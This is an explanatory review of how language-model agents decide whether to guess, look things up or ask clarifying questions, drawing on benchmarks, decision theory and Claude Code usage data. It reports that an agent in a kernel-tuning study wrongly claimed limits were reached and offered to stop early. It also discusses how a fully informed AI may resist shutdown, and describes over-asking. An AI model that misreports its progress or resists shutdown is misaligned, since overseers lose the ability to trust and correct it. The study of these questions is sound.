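# Clarifying questions by language-model agents: uncertainty about the user's goal and about the environment

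## What an agent may not know, and how it can find out

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions. The model takes an action, such as calling a booking system, editing a file or running a search, then reads the result and chooses the next action. People tend to give these agents short instructions that leave things out. The agent can guess the missing information, look for it, or ask the user for it with a clarifying question.

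Suppose a traveler asks an airline's agent to "move my flight to a later one". The next departure, an evening flight and a flight tomorrow morning would all fit the request, and only the traveler knows which she means. This is intent uncertainty, which means not knowing what the user wants, including unstated preferences and which reading of the request the user had in mind. The agent also does not know whether the later flights have seats or whether the ticket allows changes. The traveler may not know either, but the booking system holds both facts. This is environmental uncertainty, which means not knowing the state of the task, such as what a record contains, what a piece of code does, or whether an action is possible. The traveler's request is underspecified because it leaves out something the agent needs in order to choose the right action, in this case the time.

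Fare rules of this kind appear in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents. Under its airline policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified. The booking tool does not enforce this rule, so an agent that skips the check can make a change the airline forbids.

Some gaps fit neither class well. The same policy requires the agent to collect every passenger's date of birth for a new booking. If a companion's date of birth is missing from the airline's records, the agent has to get it from the traveler. It is a user-held fact, which is not a preference but which only the user or their organization can supply. Companies have many such facts, such as what the sales department counts as an "active customer". *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses another example, the version of the operating system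 on a user's computer, which the user knows and the assistant does not. Sometimes the user has to go and check. *τ²-bench*, a successor to τ-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the user and the agent have tools in these tasks, much as in a call to technical support.

Conversely, the environment sometimes contains the answer to a question that seems to be one for the user. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analyzed 100 coding sessions between users and agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary, and the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. In the paper's running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through,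 so a plain retry would charge customers twice. The user wanted each order charged once but had not thought to mention it. An airline agent with access to the traveler's calendar might likewise learn, without asking, that the traveler has a meeting that ends at four.

### Four ways to respond

The agent can act on an assumption and rebook the traveler onto the next departure. It can make a read-only lookup, a tool call that returns information and changes nothing, such as a search for seats. It can ask the traveler what time she has in mind. Or it can make a permission request, which asks the user to approve an action the agent already knows how to take, such as "I can move you to the 18:40 for $60. Shall I?" The τ-bench airline policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" in this way before it changes any booking.

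Permission requests and clarifying questions both interrupt the work to address the user, but their value can differ considerably. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants to delete some files, and her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has deletion code that works on only one version, also equally likely to be either, and it can see which. Running compatible code has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Running 2.0 code on version 1.0 crashes the system, for a payoff of −5, while running 1.0 code on version 2.0 only fails, for a payoff of −1.

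If the assistant always requests permission without describing the code, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and requests permission only for modern code. If the assistant could instead ask a clarifying question about the version number, without penalty, it would run only compatible code and average 2. Requesting permission without describing the code does poorly because the user has to decide with only half of the relevant information.

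### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of information of a question or a lookup is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns the answer before choosing. To use invented numbers for the flight example, suppose the request has two plausible readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A wrong booking counts as a loss of 100, a question as a loss of 5 for the traveler's time and patience, and a lookup as a loss of 1.

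An agent that guesses picks the likelier reading and is wrong 40% of the time, for an average loss of 40. Asking results in a loss of 5, assuming the traveler answers clearly. Looking up seats and fares results in an average loss of 41, because the lookup adds 1 and the agent still has to guess what the traveler wants.

Now suppose the agent knows what the traveler wants but not whether her fare rule permits the change. The rule permits it with probability 0.7, and making a forbidden change again means a loss of 100. Acting without checking therefore has an expected loss of 30, while looking up the rule has a loss of 1. If the traveler knows the rule half the time, asking her has an expected loss of 20, which is 5 for the question plus half of 30 for the times she doesn't know and the agent acts without checking.

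| What the agent does not know | Act on an assumption | Look | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which later flight the traveler wants | 40 | 41 | 5 |
| Whether the fare allows a change | 30 | 1 | 20 |

The agent is about equally unsure in the two rows, but the best response differs. An agent that decided based only on its uncertainty, always asking above some threshold, would do well in the first row and waste 19 in the second. The half-informed traveler is also realistic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that users can mostly clarify what task they have in mind, but may not know other missing information either.

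When the agent is uncertain about both the user's goal and the environment, the order of looking and asking matters. Looking counts as 1 and asking as 5. If the agent looks first, it needs to ask only in the 70% of cases where the fare allows a change, so the total averages 4.5. If it asks first and then looks, the total is 6, and in 30% of cases it has made the traveler choose a flight she cannot have.

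Asking is not always worthwhile, even when the request is ambiguous. With these costs, the agent should ask only if its best guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If 97% of travelers who write "a later one" mean the next departure, guessing costs 3 on average and asking costs 5. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the similar example of "She's from Boston", which could mean Boston, Georgia, but almost never does. A preference that would not change the booking is not worth asking about, however unsure the agent is of it.

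The general result behind this arithmetic is a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. In the form that Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives it, with the notation slightly simplified:

$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}[f]$$

Here *f* ranges over the available actions and *E* over the possible answers. The left side is the value of hearing the answer and then taking the best action, and the right side is the value of acting now. The two are equal when no answer would change the choice, as when the agent looks up seats to find out what the traveler wants. The theorem applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and loses no utility by asking. Real questions take time and effort, so an agent should ask only when the difference between the two sides is larger than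 the utility lost by asking.

### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers already use two terms that seem to apply here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and cannot be reduced. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure for lack of data.

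Zhang and Choi treat ambiguity in a request as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, yet they remove it by asking the user. Under roughly the same division, uncertainty about the fare rule would be epistemic and uncertainty about the traveler's wish would be aleatoric. Zhang and Choi look for cases where aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low, so that the system will know the right answer once it knows what the user meant. For example, a system asked "Who won the US Open?" may know both the men's and the women's champion but not which event the user means.

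Kirchhof and colleagues argue that such labels depend on what one assumes about the rest of the conversation. If it ends after the traveler's first message, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because no amount of thought about those seven words will reveal which flight she wants. The same uncertainty is epistemic if the agent has another turn, since it can ask her. They draw on Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's 2009 argument about engineering models, under which uncertainty counts as reducible until the agent decides to stop asking, and becomes reducible again if it thinks of a new question.

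Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion from decision theory. They measure uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from the best action under its present beliefs. In the flight example, this is 40 for the traveler's wish and 30 for the fare rule. They show that one must specify how the agent will gather data before splitting such a number into reducible and irreducible parts. An agent that can ask the traveler can remove all of the 40, while one that can only look things up can remove none of it. Lookups remove all of the 30, and questions to this traveler remove half of it.

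This objection seems right, but it weakens the labels more than the underlying idea. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful shorthand if writers define them. Entropy formulas that claim to calculate the two separately have not settled the matter, because the two estimates were strongly correlated, at between 0.8 and 0.999, in experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite. Distinguishing intent uncertainty from environmental uncertainty avoids the problem because it sorts gaps in knowledge by whether they concern a person's wish or the state of the task. Which action would close a given gap still has to be decided case by case.

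### Asking and deference

The same arithmetic supports an argument about why an AI system would accept human control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility but is unsure what the action is worth to her. If she allows exactly the actions that are good for her, waiting is never worse than the other moves, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Neth retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant thinks an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, Alice, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Proposing the booking is worth 18, because Alice accepts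 with probability 0.6 and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the robot's incentive to wait to its uncertainty about the human's preferences and the assumption that she is good at acting on them.

Missing facts can also give a system a reason to defer, but that reason disappears once the system has the facts. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that already observes everything the human observes never needs to defer in optimal play. If the file-deleting assistant learns which version is running, it can decide alone. Doubt about the goal need not end this way, since reading about hotels doesn't settle what Alice likes, but it can end. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that learns all it can about its goal by watching people and then has no further reason to defer. Such an AI may resist shutdown even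 earlier, because it expects to reach that point. Deference can also fail while the doubt lasts. In a variant that Neth discusses, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and proposing it has an expected value of 40.5, compared with 40 for booking it. If the assistant had little more than a 1% chance of mishearing Alice's yes or no, that advantage would disappear. An agent's question is therefore weak evidence of doubt about the goal, unless one also knows what the agent does once it has the facts.

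### How researchers test for it

Most tests start from a complete task with a known solution and delete a detail. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) adapted two existing test sets, one about online shopping and one about household chores, so that half the tasks were underspecified and an agent that always asked would be wrong half the time. Two scores measure how well an agent decides when to ask. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that were needed, and it falls with over-asking, or asking when no question was necessary. Question recall is the share of needed questions that the agent asked, and it falls with under-asking, or acting when a question was needed. Studies differ in what they count; Matsnev counts tasks, however many questions the agent asks in each.

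A stricter design uses matched pairs of tasks that differ in only one feature, so that a researcher can trace a change in behavior to that feature. If the feature is a deleted preference, however, the pair varies only uncertainty about the user's intent. An agent that asks more questions after the deletion has noticed that something is missing, but it might have asked just as readily about a fare rule that it could have looked up. Only a test that also withholds facts that the agent can look up in the environment would reveal this.

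Because paying people to answer an agent's questions is slow and expensive, most studies use a simulated user, a language model or program that answers in place of a person. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues gave a language model a hidden instruction to play a customer. One such customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves the most money. The agent can't see this instruction and must find out what the customer wants through conversation. It has a written policy and tools for reading from and writing to a database. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same setup in several later tests.

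An agent passes a τ-bench task if the database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the required information. This makes scoring fast, but an agent that guesses the customer's wish correctly scores the same as one that asks. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can also pass after processing a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. Every task involves both the customer's wishes and facts in the database, so the success rate alone does not show which of them an agent handles badly.

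SWE-bench, the other common starting point, consists of repairs to real software. The agent receives a problem report from the code-sharing site GitHub, edits the code, and passes if the program's unit tests succeed. The original version has no user to ask, so researchers who study clarifying questions shorten the report and give the full text to a simulated user.

Simulated users make this easier for the agent than people would. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, against 1% for the simulator built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and simulators tended to give order numbers and other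 details at the start. An agent has less need to ask clarifying questions when the customer volunteers everything. The participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

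## Why Claude Code stops to ask its users

Records of real use show how agents behave with people instead of simulated users, but researchers cannot control what the user or the agent knows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to study when the agent stopped by itself and when users interrupted it. The records covered ordinary work from late 2025 and early 2026, so the study did not vary intent uncertainty or environmental uncertainty. It compared simple tasks with complex ones, which probably involve more of both.

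Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary of the findings that CFA UK, a British society of investment professionals, reposted. Anthropic interprets the increase in questions as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", meaning that it tends to ask more when it has more reason for doubt.

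### The reasons for stopping

To learn why the agent stopped, Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Claude read each pause along with the surrounding session, then grouped similar reasons. Staff merged some closely related groups and edited their names. The percentages below are Anthropic's. The last column, added for this report, applies the distinction between intent and environmental uncertainty to Anthropic's short labels, and someone else might sort a few of them differently.

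| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What the agent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Intent, environment or permission |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Environment |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Intent |
| To request credentials, tokens or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | Permission |

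These add up to 92%, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive.

The 13% class is the clearest case of intent uncertainty, although an incomplete request may also omit a fact that the user holds, such as which of two servers the company has retired. In the 12% class, the goal and the method may both be clear, but the agent lacks a password. The 11% class consists of the model's requests for permission, which are in addition to the prompts that the software itself produces. According to the entry on Claude Code in the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, the product requires permission to run shell commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started. These prompts depend on the user's settings and appear whether or not the model is uncertain.

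The 21% class consists of requests for diagnostic information and test results, which are facts about the environment that an agent can often look up itself. Asking is the only option when, for example, the error appears only on the user's phone or the logs are on a server the agent can't reach. But if Claude Code could have run the tests itself, asking the user to run them is over-asking. The published figures combine these two situations.

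The largest class of questions, those offering a choice between approaches, is also the hardest to sort. Suppose a user wants a search page to load faster, and Claude Code offers either to store recent results or to rewrite the database query. The question could be about the user's intent, since stored results may be a few minutes old and she has to decide whether that is acceptable. If she cares only about speed, the right choice depends on where the time goes, which the agent could measure. If it has already measured this and prefers the rewrite, it is asking for permission. The agent could use the same words in all three cases, so one would have to see whether it still asks after it has the measurements.

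We can't tell from the table which kind of uncertainty causes more stops, because this class makes up 35% of them. Depending on how much of the class belongs to each kind, intent uncertainty could account for 13% to 48% of stops and environmental uncertainty for 21% to 56%.

### What the increase on harder tasks can show

A complex task usually leaves more of the user's wishes unstated and involves more code that the agent hasn't read, so either kind of uncertainty could explain an increase in questions. Anthropic's table of reasons doesn't separate the two explanations, because it combines tasks of every complexity. As a hypothetical example, suppose Claude Code stops 100 times on a set of simple tasks, for reasons in the proportions above, and 200 times on an equal number of complex ones. The extra 100 stops could all be questions about vague requests, raising their count from 13 to 113,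 or all be requests for diagnostic information, raising theirs from 21 to 121.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to stop. An agent with a fixed 2% chance of asking at each step would ask at least once in 18% of ten-step tasks and 45% of thirty-step tasks, even if it couldn't tell which tasks were hard. But users also get more chances to interrupt a long task, and the agent's stops rose faster than their interruptions, which is some evidence against this explanation. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who interrupt in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. That should have narrowed the difference between the rise in stops and the rise in interruptions.

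However, Plan Mode alone could raise the number of times Claude Code stops to ask. In this mode, Claude Code works out a plan with the user before it changes anything, and the AI Agent Index likens it to a simple chatbot. If users turn on Plan Mode mainly for difficult work, it would increase the number of questions on complex tasks even if the model were no better at recognizing its own uncertainty. It would probably increase the 35% class in particular, because much of planning is presenting the user with possible approaches. Anthropic gives Plan Mode as one reason not to overstate the finding.

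Another difficulty is that Claude did the classification, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying sessions. A model can judge from a transcript what a question appears to be for, but the agent may have asked it for a different reason. Claude may also have treated a lot of back-and-forth as a sign of a complex task, in which case it rated some sessions as complex because they contained many questions. There is no direct evidence of this, but Anthropic's staff found a one-sided error when they checked a related label, whether a person was involved in an agent's action. Claude was nearly always correct when it found nobody, but it sometimes found a person where there was none.

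The most important gap is that nobody recorded which questions were necessary. Without that record, one can't calculate the precision or recall of the questions, which is why experiments delete requirements on purpose. An agent that asked twice as many useless questions on hard tasks would produce the same increase. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needless questions and may not stop at the right moments.

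Users' reasons for interrupting offer some evidence about under-asking. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In some of these, the agent presumably went ahead without a fact it should have asked for or looked up, but in others it may have just made a mistake. In another 5% of interruptions, users changed the requirements partway through, and an earlier question might not have helped if they had only just changed their minds. The sample also leaves out bad assumptions that users never noticed.

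Anthropic adds that its data cover only one company's models and that Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software engineering. Code is easy to test, so users may tolerate more guessing in software than in fields such as law or medicine.

### Questions that offer to stop

*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the assumption made so far that an agent always asks because it lacks something. The study used coding agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, while a person sent occasional short messages. It mainly examines the person's questions to the agent, but it also counts the agent's questions to the person. Across nine Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop.

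There was little doubt about the main goal in these sessions, because the researchers wrote it as a condition that a program could check, such as the new kernel being at least as fast as the starting one in every test scenario. Whenever the agent tried to end its turn with the condition unmet, a script sent it back to work with a list of what remained, which happened 59 times. The agent was less certain about the environment and often didn't know what was slowing the kernel down.

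When the agent offers to stop short of a known target, it is asking the user to accept less. That can be a reasonable question about intent, since someone may prefer a good kernel today to a slightly faster one next week. But the user may decide badly if the agent is wrong about what is still possible, as it sometimes was in these sessions. In its messages, the agent claimed 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. In one case, a kernel ran at 0.84 times the speed of the best existing version, and the agent blamed a shortage of registers, the chip's fastest memory. The user asked whether this was really a limit. Further work brought the kernel to between 0.95 and 0.96 times that speed, and the agent acknowledged that its conclusion had been wrong.

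In another case, the agent believed it had reached a ceiling at 1.02 times the reference speed, averaged over the scenarios. A question from the person led it to measure the surrounding program as well as the kernel. It found that each call wasted 2 to 5 microseconds outside the kernel, and removing this delay raised the average to 1.13. Oliaro and colleagues point out that the agent could have made the measurement at any earlier step and had lacked only a reason to look. The agent could have resolved this uncertainty about the environment with its own tools, but it had mistaken its belief for a fact. An agent that makes this mistake has no doubts to report, so it might offer to stop when the useful next step is another measurement.

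It is unclear whether any of the 24 offers were based on these two claims. An option to stop may also have been one of several in a question about something else. And nine sessions on one kind of task, supervised by the people who built the system, can't show how often coding agents generally offer to stop. Still, the offers make Anthropic's table harder to interpret, because a question such as "Should I try a different design or keep this one?" would fit in the 35% class even if the agent asked it mainly because it was ready to finish.

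### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) presents clarifying questions as a way to keep the assistant from pursuing the wrong goal. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. This approach resembles the value-of-information rule.

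OpenAI lists different remedies for mistakes in a task the assistant has understood. These include limiting side effects, avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, and expressing uncertainty. This division is close, but not identical, to the one between uncertainty about intent and uncertainty about the environment. OpenAI's example of a mistake in an understood task, a wrong medication dose, could come from bad reasoning about facts the assistant already has.

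OpenAI has leaned toward letting agents proceed on assumptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, lists a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The rule is a guideline, the spec's lowest level of authority, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision added that an agent may act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, and should prefer reversible actions. In a March 2026 explanation of the spec, OpenAI wrote that it expects models doing agentic work to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. An agent that followed all of this would name a new file without asking, but would check before deleting old ones if it was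 unsure that the user wanted them deleted. OpenAI's summaries of its December 2025 and August 2026 revisions do not mention clarifying questions.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It considers clear rules most justified where errors are so costly that predictability becomes critical, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. When a request leaves something out, Claude therefore usually has to judge for itself whether to ask.

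In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. It also recommends training models to recognize their own uncertainty and raise issues with people. The advice about ambiguous tasks mostly concerns the user's intent, but the broader recommendation covers every kind of uncertainty. An airline's agent that followed it literally could ask a traveler about a fare rule that the agent could quickly look up.

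These documents describe intended behavior, which models follow only in part. OpenAI measured compliance with its Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a March 2026 model. Those scores cover the whole document, including tone and personality, so a model could score well and still ask questions at the wrong times.

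## Coding and database tasks with missing requirements

Researchers who remove information from a complete task know which questions are necessary, which Anthropic's records of Claude Code don't show.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle missing requirements using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from SWE-bench that human reviewers considered clear enough to act on. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, typically without its code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. The study varied what the user had told the agent while keeping the code environment the same.

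All six models did better when the prompt required them to ask questions than when they had only the summary. With required questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%. Without this requirement, the models rarely asked. In a second experiment, each agent received a full report or a summary at random, along with an instruction that permitted questions. Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions for 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full reports. When the instruction described questions as critical to success, those figures were 82% and 3%. If half of the reports were summaries, then summaries made up 88% of the cases in which it asked questions under the neutral instruction and 96% under the stronger one.

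Other models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instruction, and Llama 3.1, under moderate encouragement, asked questions on 91% of the summaries and 95% of the full reports. However, the experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that read the code for longer before asking.

### What a vague report leaves out

A shortened report can omit facts about the state of the task as well as what the user wants. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined 112 SWE-bench reports that reviewers had rated as badly underspecified. Of these, 65% lacked information about the error, such as the message the program printed, 37% lacked implementation details, and 33% lacked the expected behavior. The expected behavior depends on the user's intent, while an error message describes the state of the task. An agent that knows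 what the user did to trigger the error can sometimes obtain the message by running the program.

When some of these categories were hidden in 700 reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error had the strongest association with success, roughly three times that of information about the expected behavior, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Much of the benefit of asking in such experiments may therefore come from learning facts about the environment rather than the user's preferences.

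In Ambig-SWE, agents could also ask the simulated user which files needed changes, although they could find this out by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations from the user in 9% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 in 12%, and DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 in about 30%. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately.

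This is some evidence that the stronger agents separated questions for the user from questions for the code. But the agents had to ask something in this experiment, and asking for a file had no cost. It may even have helped, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks in which it obtained file locations and 38% of the others. (The agent itself chose when to ask, so the tasks may have differed in other ways.)

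Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig trained a small model (8 billion parameters) only to write clarifying questions. They rewarded it for questions that a user could probably answer and that were about the more useful kinds of information. An agent given answers to these questions solved as many tasks as one that used questions from GPT-5, with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. One limitation is that they counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not, even if the agent could have found the answer in the code.

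### A separate agent that looks for gaps

An agent busy with a repair may not notice that the request is incomplete. In *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), a second agent reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information while the main agent explores and edits the code. On shortened SWE-bench Verified reports, the pair solved 69.40% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could also ask clarifying questions.

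According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post on the revised paper, the same model solved 54.80% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.40% with full reports. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the loss. The comparison with a single agent doesn't rule out the possibility that the second agent helped partly by adding computation and another look at the work.

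The pair asked questions in 68.8% of tasks and solved 66% of those. In the other 31.2%, it solved 76.92%, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.56%. If these last two figures refer to the same tasks, the agent that couldn't ask must have solved only about 44% of the tasks where the pair asked. The pair seems to have stayed silent mostly where a question would not have helped. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, had the same overall success rate of 69.40% in this system, but it asked in 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions per task.

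Like Ambig-SWE, this experiment varied the report but not the code. An early abstract described the pair as having "well-calibrated uncertainty". The revised abstract changed this to "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior", which is closer to what the experiment measured, because agents can ask more questions on harder tasks regardless of what makes those tasks hard.

Newer models still have trouble deciding when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) used the Ask or Assume method as a baseline for agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models, and reports that these baseline agents often failed to ask necessary questions on a set of programming problems.

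### HiL-Bench and the rule against lookups

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) introduced HiL-Bench, a set of 150 software repairs and 150 database tasks that require turning an English question into an SQL query. Annotators gave each task three to five "blockers", or gaps that the agent cannot close by exploring, for a total of 1,131.

In 42% of the blockers, information is missing. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but "quick" is not defined. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

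The ambiguous requests in HiL-Bench mostly involve uncertainty about the user's goal. Many of the missing items are better described as facts the user knows, such as a racing team's internal definition of a quick pit stop. HiL-Bench doesn't separate these two classes, and an agent can treat them alike because it has to ask in both cases.

Each blocker had to meet seven criteria. Most important here, the agent must not be able to find or infer the answer from anything it can read, including the code, the database and its documentation. It must not be able to guess the answer either, so the annotators could not remove a common default such as three retries. As a check, the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models solved at most 5% of the time without help and that at least one model solved about 90% of the time with all the answers.

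The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve at most one blocker, and questions that are too broad get no answer. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, adds that the prompt tells agents to use the tool for information they can't resolve from the environment. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents apply a rule they are given for when to ask.

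The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of question precision *P* and blocker recall *R*:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

HiL-Bench counts individual questions and blockers, whereas Matsnev counts whole tasks. A question counts as needed if it targets a blocker. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. An agent that found the same four with five questions would score 80%. Precision doesn't show why a question failed to target a blocker, because a vague question about the user's wishes and a clear question about something the agent could have looked up both count as irrelevant.

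### How four models did

Elfeki and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all answers given | Solved when it had to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
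| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% | 1.7 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 6.6 |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 4.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% | 1.5 |
| Software | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% | 2.7 |
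| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% | 4.7 |

Every model solved far fewer tasks when it had to ask for the missing information. The OpenAI models' main problem was asking too few questions. A database task has four blockers on average, and each needs its own question, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question per task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about as often on software tasks as on database tasks, but its software questions were much less accurate. The researchers suggest that gaps are harder for agents to notice in software tasks because agents know common engineering practice well and fill in the details from habit.

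The large drops in success partly reflect the scoring, because an agent generally has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. As a rough calculation, an agent that independently finds each of four blockers with probability 0.62 will find all four in about 15% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it will find all four at least once in 38% of tasks. Claude's result on database tasks was also 38%, even though it asked about most of the blockers. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4-Pro, which solved 17%, so its successful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

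The paper's leaderboard, which includes more models, mostly agrees with these results. However, it lists GPT-5.3-Codex's precision on database tasks as 55% instead of 25%. The model asked few questions on those tasks, and this discrepancy makes it unclear whether they were also poor.

### Looking in order to know what to ask

The researchers also tested whether agents could have asked all their questions at the start. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the ask_human tool, but did not let it inspect the database, run queries or read the documentation. Its blocker recall fell from 63% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the text of the request.

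This is the only comparison in HiL-Bench that varies the agent's access to the environment while keeping the user's missing requirements the same. Seeing more of the environment showed the agent what it had to ask. For example, one database has seven similarly labeled rating columns, and the request doesn't specify which one is the "overall" rating. An agent can't ask which column the user means until it knows there are several. In contrast, the text that a search agent retrieves can make it ask less.

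Other blockers should have been visible without the database. "Quick pit stops" is vague, and an agent that can't look anything up has more reason to ask what it means, since the user is its only source. Claude's recall of 11% suggests that it didn't adjust for this. It may have assumed that the database would define such terms, which would be reasonable for an agent that was about to check it.

### How the models failed

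Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, Elfeki and colleagues sorted more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by the type of mistake.

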